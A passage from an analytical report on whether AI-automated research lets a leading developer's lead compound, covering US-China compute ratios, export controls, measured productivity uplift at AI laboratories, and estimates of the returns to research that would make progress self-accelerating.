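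The two-developer model needs one more exponent to include this. The new exponent, m, is the percentage rise in a developer's hardware that follows, through extra revenue, from a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency. The loop strength is then r(s + m) instead of rs. If r = 1, s = 0.5 and the hardware ratio starts at 5, setting m to 0.25 raises the ceiling on the algorithmic ratio from 25 to 625, and the hardware ratio itself climbs to 25. If m is 0.5, there is no ceiling. These values are only illustrations, but they show how an economic loop too weak to matter alone could make a moderate research loop explosive.

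The leading American companies turn money into chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute spending reportedly doubled in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third, by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of this money went to a competitor, because Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre.

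In this case, revenue narrowed the compute ratio. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If capacity grows at the same rates, the two will be level by spring 2027. The economic loop favours the developer that sells the most AI, which may not be the one that started with the most hardware.

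The United States, which leads China in compute, also earns more from AI. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Chinese firms can draw on other income, such as advertising and cloud services, but their money buys less compute. The AI Futures Project cited reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and estimated that export controls had made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these figures imply that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which would keep the national ratio near its present level.

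However, leading developers' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and their share keeps growing by a third each year, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

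### Chinese production, imports and smuggling

China's own chip production is too small to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Huawei has been using a stockpile of foreign-made memory that will probably run out this year. If it has only Chinese-made memory to use, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

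These are flows of new chips, whereas k is a ratio of the stocks in use. If China had only chips from Huawei and its domestic competitors, the national ratio would therefore rise well above 7 over the next few years as new American chips outnumbered old ones. Foreign chips have kept this from happening. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If its median estimate is right and the 10% national share includes these chips, the ratio would have been above 10 without smuggling.

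Legal sales could move the ratio further than smuggling has. In January 2026 the US government eased its rules on exports to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the newest. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including a cap on the exports' total processing power at half of what American customers receive. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so three million of them would more than double the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

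### Rented compute and the November 2026 rule

Customs records also miss the chips that Chinese developers use without importing them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogued large AI systems by country, cautions that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach many systems through cloud services. According to the US government, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, bought systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and also rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, July 2026). Moonshot was later reportedly seeking to rent more chips in Europe, which US law did not then restrict (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, early November 2026).

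Two weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around export restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Since November 19, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia into China.

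The first reports of an effect came within days. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters story, based on people familiar with the companies, that Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to twelve or more. Another developer, Z.AI, may not release its next model until 2027. These are expectations under a rule barely two weeks old, and nobody yet knows how many licences the government will grant or how well it will enforce the rule. But a doubled interval is about what we would expect if Moonshot lost half its compute and kept training models of the same size.

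### A changed ratio or a compounding lead

The rule alone could widen the gap between American and Chinese models in 2027, so a wider gap would not by itself show that the American lead is compounding. Suppose the rule halves the compute of the leading Chinese project and so raises k from 5 to 10. With shared algorithms, the gap grows from 10 index points to 15 even if AI does no research. With separate algorithms and s = 0.5, the same change eventually adds about 14 points, 5 from the follower's smaller training runs and 9 from its research falling further behind.

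Slower releases would also make the follower look worse. If a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, compared with six months old for a developer that releases once a year. At 14 points of progress a year, the extra three months would add 3 or 4 points to the average gap between released models.

To detect compounding at a fixed ratio, an observer therefore has to estimate both projects' research and training compute at the start and end of the period, then subtract the widening that the change in hardware would have caused on its own. The correction can also go the other way, because large H200 sales could narrow the gap and hide the effect of a strong research loop.

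If a leader's better models earn revenue that buys more chips, its lead compounds in the ordinary sense. But that lead grows through the hardware ratio, so export policy, investors' decisions and limits on chip production can all interrupt it. A lead that grows with k fixed would be much harder for the follower or a regulator to stop.

### Why the date matters

The AI Futures Project expected the critical period of AI-driven research to come in 2027 and 2028, when China would still depend on scarce or inefficient chips. It thought China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls was mediocre, and by the late 2030s if it was strict. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if AI progress turned out slower than forecast, partly because China can expand its electricity supply more easily.

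More recent evidence suggests that hardware parity is further off than the early part of that range. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei's main hope of better chips after that is to stack layers of processor circuitry, and its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030. Even if the plan works, it will take years to substantially change the stock of chips in use.

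The leader's growth may slow at about the same time. Once the top American developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth would require them to more than double capital spending every year, starting from what Epoch AI estimates is perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A follower whose chip industry is still expanding from a low base could then gain on them.

The hardware ratio may therefore be much higher at the start if the loop becomes strong in 2028 rather than 2035. An algorithmic head start fades when loop strength is below one and grows when it is above one, so the years of greatest hardware advantage would matter most if AI-driven research became self-sustaining during them.

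## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

AI now writes most of the code at some leading laboratories, but there is much less evidence that their models are improving faster because of it. Published estimates of AI's effect on research range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Much of that spread arises because some people measure how fast a programmer finishes a task, others how much a researcher gets done in a week, and others how fast a company's models improve. Even when AI makes coding much faster, AI progress may speed up only a little.

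### From faster coding to better models

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output. It is usually smaller than the gain in coding speed, because researchers also plan, discuss and interpret results. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. Work that used to take eight hours, four of them coding, now takes five, so output rises 1.6-fold. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit the gain from those that do, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In this example, even instantaneous coding would only double output.

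Algorithmic progress speeds up by less than the uplift because it also depends on compute for experiments. If staff and compute each contribute with an exponent of one half, an uplift of 1.6 multiplies research effort by its square root, or 1.26. Overall progress speeds up by even less because it also depends on hardware. In the baseline example, hardware and algorithms each tripled every year, so each supplied half of the progress. If algorithms now improve 1.26 times as fast and hardware grows as before, the fourfold gain in coding speed makes capability improve 13% faster.

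The table repeats this calculation for larger gains. Pace means index points per year, relative to the pace without AI tools.

| Change in the researcher's work | Uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 4 times as fast, the other half unchanged | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| All work 2 times as fast | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| All work 4 times as fast | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
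| All work 9 times as fast | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through the same steps. She estimates that doubling the pace of capability progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which in turn requires an uplift of roughly four to nine.

She adds that an uplift of this size would not sustain the faster pace. Researchers who work faster use up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold progress at its new speed. She guesses that after several months of acceleration, the necessary uplift may be about ten. A single large productivity gain is therefore not enough to make a lead compound, because each new model has to raise research output further.

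### Trials and surveys of individual workers

The best-designed study of individual productivity is one of the oldest, a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues ran in early 2025 at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

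The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, because most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could handle twelve-hour tasks. The trial is still the best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, in this case by about 40 percentage points.

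METR then tried to repeat the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. New recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown. But by then many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most, and METR (2026) treats its result as a likely lower bound. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial measuring the benefit of a more capable model among the data they most wanted.

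With trials harder to run, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Respondents reported that AI made their work roughly three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers can be right, because AI also speeds up work that matters little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day to code by hand, but would probably have managed without the chart. Research effort in the two-developer model corresponds more closely to value than to speed.

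AI can speed up tasks by much more than it increases the value of the work done. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that the agent sped up the tasks it assisted with by a factor of between 1.5 and 13, partly because some people ran several agents at once. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, which its author thinks is substantially lower. The figures exclude work done without the agent and include tasks that people took on only because the agent made them easier.

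Self-reports have the same problem, and also require people to imagine a working week without AI, which few of them have had recently. The wording of the question matters too, because a respondent may answer about coding speed when asked about research output, or about their best days instead of the average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends asking staff who understand exactly how the definitions of uplift differ, and preferably having an outsider ask them. Anthropic's staff survey, which prompted that criticism, is the best-known estimate from inside a laboratory.

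### What the laboratories report about their own work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The model's system card, which describes its capabilities and risks, also reported a figure of roughly four. Anthropic expects the true increase in March was somewhat smaller. Cunningham and colleagues call fourfold "very likely" an overestimate, though they use it to calculate how strong the feedback loop could be.

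An earlier Anthropic survey asked 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean uplift of about 2.5. This doesn't show that a new model raised uplift from 2.5 to 4 within months, because the figure of 4 is a median from a larger sample. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and considered it little evidence either way about the level of risk.

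Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's codebase as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April. But code is an input to research, and agents may write longer programs than people would. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

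Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that the figure implies a large gain in research. He calculates that if a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under all the standard economic models he tries. A simple version of the calculation assumes that coding and other work contribute equally to research. Eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, then multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding contributes only a third, output is multiplied by the cube root of eight, which is 2.

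Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the equal-value assumption is probably the weakest. One reply to Kwa on the forum LessWrong suggests that a team can use the extra code to test more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. That code would then have some value, but much less per line. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but nobody would have spent that long on the job, so it didn't save the company four years of labour.

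Anthropic has also found that reviewing code has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Engineers can generate changes faster than colleagues can check them, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, which means running coding models for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the models far more useful than it did at the start of the year. But the share must have started at 1% or less, and if it started at 0.01%, it is still only 1%. The size of the share would be more informative than its growth, because the AI Futures Project expected a leading company to use 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers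 once they did much of the work. OpenAI's statement also doesn't show how much extra research this compute produced.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

The most direct evidence comes from a METR study at Anthropic between August and October 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

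METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Progress can speed up without automated research, as it did across the industry from about April 2024, before coding agents such as Claude Code existed.

The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration would be measurement error. The scores also come mostly from well-specified tasks, and *AI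 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

Readers also can't check the central judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test the argument most directly. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Acceleration at Anthropic would therefore come from people working with AI rather than from AI replacing them.

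Anthropic had given a slightly lower estimate in August, publicly describing the gain from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

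Even a doubling would have surprised many forecasters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR exercise from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so an index improving 1.9 times as fast implies that effective compute is growing at 1.9 times its old rate. If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic has gone almost halfway from the old rate to triple that rate in about a year.

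Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to give a different account. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

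These statements conflict less than they appear to. Google's 88% and Anthropic's 80% measure different things, because an engineer who directs an agent and corrects its work contributes to a change that AI mostly wrote. Modest productivity gains are also hard to see in an index. If AI made Google's researchers 1.5 times as productive, the arithmetic above implies that its models would improve only about 11% faster, a difference nobody could reliably detect from a few releases.

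AI can also be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. A laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep progressing at the same pace, and Google used to get that increase by adding staff and chips. If AI now provides part of the increase, Kavukcuoglu could be right about its importance while the index stays on its old trend. More frequent releases don't prove that progress has accelerated either, since each may bring a smaller improvement.

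Anthropic's results are also roughly consistent with one another. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace, it raised the pace by a factor of 1.72. Working backwards through the earlier steps gives an uplift of about six, or about 2.7 using METR's lower figure of 1.4. The fourfold answer from March lies between them, while the twelvefold uplift that Cotra says staff now report informally is higher than either. But the agreement is loose, because the whole range from 1.1 to 2.9 implies an uplift between 1.3 and 16, even if we assume that staff and compute matter equally.

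AI seems to have made research at leading American laboratories considerably more productive, probably by a factor of two or more at Anthropic, and has probably sped up Anthropic's progress. It is much less certain that AI has doubled that progress, and Google's data show no sign of a comparable acceleration.

### Execution and judgement

AI is strongest where a person has already set the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold gain here doesn't mean real training runs could become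 52 times as fast.

Agents have also begun to run whole projects. In the safety experiment mentioned earlier, Anthropic's agents tried to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could do with correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method they found did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

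Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues extended this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Here too, people had defined the faults and how to measure them.

Judgement is harder to test because there is often no correct answer. Anthropic's most quoted result comes from 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed its models only the work before the wrong turn and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

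Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model usually makes better decisions than a researcher. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, if a researcher went wrong at one decision in ten, the model would have the better idea about 24% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares successive models on the same problems.

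TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Models had improved at many other tasks by then, so this kind of judgement may not improve automatically with general capability.

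However, AI systems don't always execute well or judge poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. They also note that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

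Anthropic argues that AI agents could greatly accelerate research even with weak judgement. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. If trying an idea takes almost no staff time, a laboratory can test ten ideas instead of working out which is best. This replaces judgement with compute, which favours the developer with more chips. Poor judgement hurts the follower more, because the follower has enough compute for fewer failed experiments.

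But if AI speeds up only some parts of AI development, the acceleration will run out. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training consists of two processes that use compute. Suppose each uses half of the total, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially where improvements are easy to check. Researchers can quickly verify that a program runs faster, but may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new model design is better.

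### Research automation in China

The compounding argument depends on a difference between the two sides, but comparable figures for Chinese laboratories are scarce. Chinese researchers are also pursuing AI-accelerated research. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a March speech at a state-backed technology forum, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, named "self-evolution" as AI's main trend for the coming year. She said that developers already had a practical path towards it. Her remarks do not indicate how much research Xiaomi has automated.

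The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built AscendGYM to test how well AI can write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and better ones get more useful work from the same hardware. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, thinks the tool will help China pursue its own form of recursive self-improvement. Writing kernels suits current models because a computer can easily check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. AI-written kernels could also be particularly valuable to a follower that has to use domestic chips with less mature software, although the gains would stop once the kernels approached the hardware's limits.

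Chinese developers also have access to coding models from both countries, so they probably receive a good part of the same uplift. If AI makes the leader's researchers four times as productive and the follower's only 2.5 times, because the follower uses older models, the leader's advantage in research effort grows from 2.2-fold to 2.8-fold. This assumes that the two have equal staff and the leader has five times the hardware. With a return to research of one and no further feedback, the larger advantage eventually adds only about 1.5 points to the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the leader's uplift were 12 and the follower's stayed at 2.5, it would add about 5 points.

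## Are the returns to AI research high enough for progress to accelerate itself?

Faster research makes progress accelerate by itself only if each round of improvements raises research effort by more than the next round needs. In the two-developer model, this means a loop strength (r × s) above one, where r is the return to research and s is the research response. Central estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 4, and there is almost no direct evidence on s. A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts loop strength below one so far, but that conclusion changes if one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of two.

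### Measuring the return to research

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, efficiency A grows at a proportional rate of δ R^λ A^(−β), where R is research effort. This rate stays constant only if effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio of the two growth rates is then λ/β, which is r. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

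Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the part of a capability gain that extra compute doesn't explain. Any error in the compute figures, which are scarce for recent models, therefore becomes an error in the efficiency estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold annual efficiency growth for pretraining, the long first phase of training, and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. With research effort tripling each year, these estimates imply r values of 1, 1.1 and 2.1, respectively.

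Some of the measured gain may also depend on growing hardware. Tadepalli draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 is about 9% a year, which would put r near 0.1. That estimate is a lower bound for a developer that keeps adding hardware, because it still gets the scale-dependent gains.

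It is also unclear whose research effort to count when estimating r. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, but Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, r is between 0.8 and 1.3 based on the laboratories' staff growth, and more than 4 based on the sector's. The laboratories' figure is better if they make most of their own discoveries, and the sector's is better if they mostly adopt other people's.

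Research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues define the growth of research effort as the average growth of staff, experimental compute and inference compute for research, weighted by each input's share of a laboratory's spending on the three. No laboratory publishes those shares. In Tadepalli's calibration, counting experimental compute as well as staff lowers r from 1.07 to 0.8.

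### Fizzle or explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an example. An automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the researchers, now four, need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

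If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers per doubling rises by less than a factor of two each time. A threefold rise corresponds to an r of 0.63, and a 50% rise to an r of 1.7. The example assumes that AI does all the research and needs only chips to run on, so s is 1 and r alone determines the outcome.

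Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of r for different kinds of software. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant to advanced AI. They think the true figure could be up to twice as high because improvements made after pretraining multiply the gains from better pretraining. It could perhaps be twice as high again because AI gains new abilities as well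 as becoming more efficient.

Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But this evidence comes from a period when researchers had more hardware for experiments each year. For a world with fixed hardware, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, which runs from half the threshold of 1 to double it.

Davidson and Houlden narrow this down in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from image recognition and make a series of explicit adjustments to arrive at a median of 1.2.

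| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other later improvements add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy gains from each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software improves | 1.2 |

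Davidson and Houlden's parameter accounts for the fact that better algorithms don't multiply experimental compute, so it corresponds to what this report calls loop strength, not to r alone. Their final estimate is close to their starting one only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. For the first correction, experiments on small models suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden used 2, but with 1.7 their final estimate would have been about 1.0.

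They then let the parameter range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above one, which is why they estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress speeds up further once AI has taken over AI research.

In their best-known results, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in a single year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. Both figures assume that AI has already automated all AI research and that hardware stays fixed.

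Much of that progress would come from the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress becomes eight times faster. If software normally supplies half of all progress, this alone would give four years of overall progress in one year, even with a loop strength of exactly one. The 60% is therefore not the chance that a lead grows without limit. At their median settings, loop strength also falls back to one after software has improved about 70-fold, because returns worsen as software nears its limits.

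The jump would still widen the gap. Suppose a follower is one year behind and the leader usually gains 14 index points a year. If the leader now makes four years' progress in a single year and the follower does the same a year later, the gap grows from 14 points to 56.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already accelerating itself while people still do much of the research. They split the research response, s, into how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and how many points an increase in algorithmic efficiency adds.

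They take r to be 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. An *e*-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 index points, so loop strength is 6.5 times the proportional rise in research effort per point. It exceeds one if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

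For an estimate of the actual figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. At the later date they use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey. The gain per point is then

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9%. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. To average 15% over those 16 points, the uplift would have had to be almost twelvefold.

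The calculation is rough. The survey was about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the difference between Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure is also probably too high. If staff and experimental compute matter equally, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, which gives about 4% per point and a loop strength of 0.28.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became far more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight points raised output by only 30%, and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The average would still be 9%, but the gain per point over the last eight would be 14%, just short of the threshold. Nobody has measured the productivity gain from one model to the next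 well enough to rule this out.

An r of 1 may also be too high for research by AI. It comes from years when people did nearly all the work, and the calculation assumes that AI effort has diminishing returns at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People could still achieve each additional 1% improvement for roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, but if they hold more widely, more AI effort will quickly use up the ideas that AI can find.

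### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli argues that self-sustaining acceleration has two separate requirements, which a single measure of AI progress obscures. In his model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace. If only capability improves, the same chips support the same number of automated researchers, who fall behind as ideas get harder to find. He calculates a return for each, and both must exceed one for the acceleration to sustain itself.

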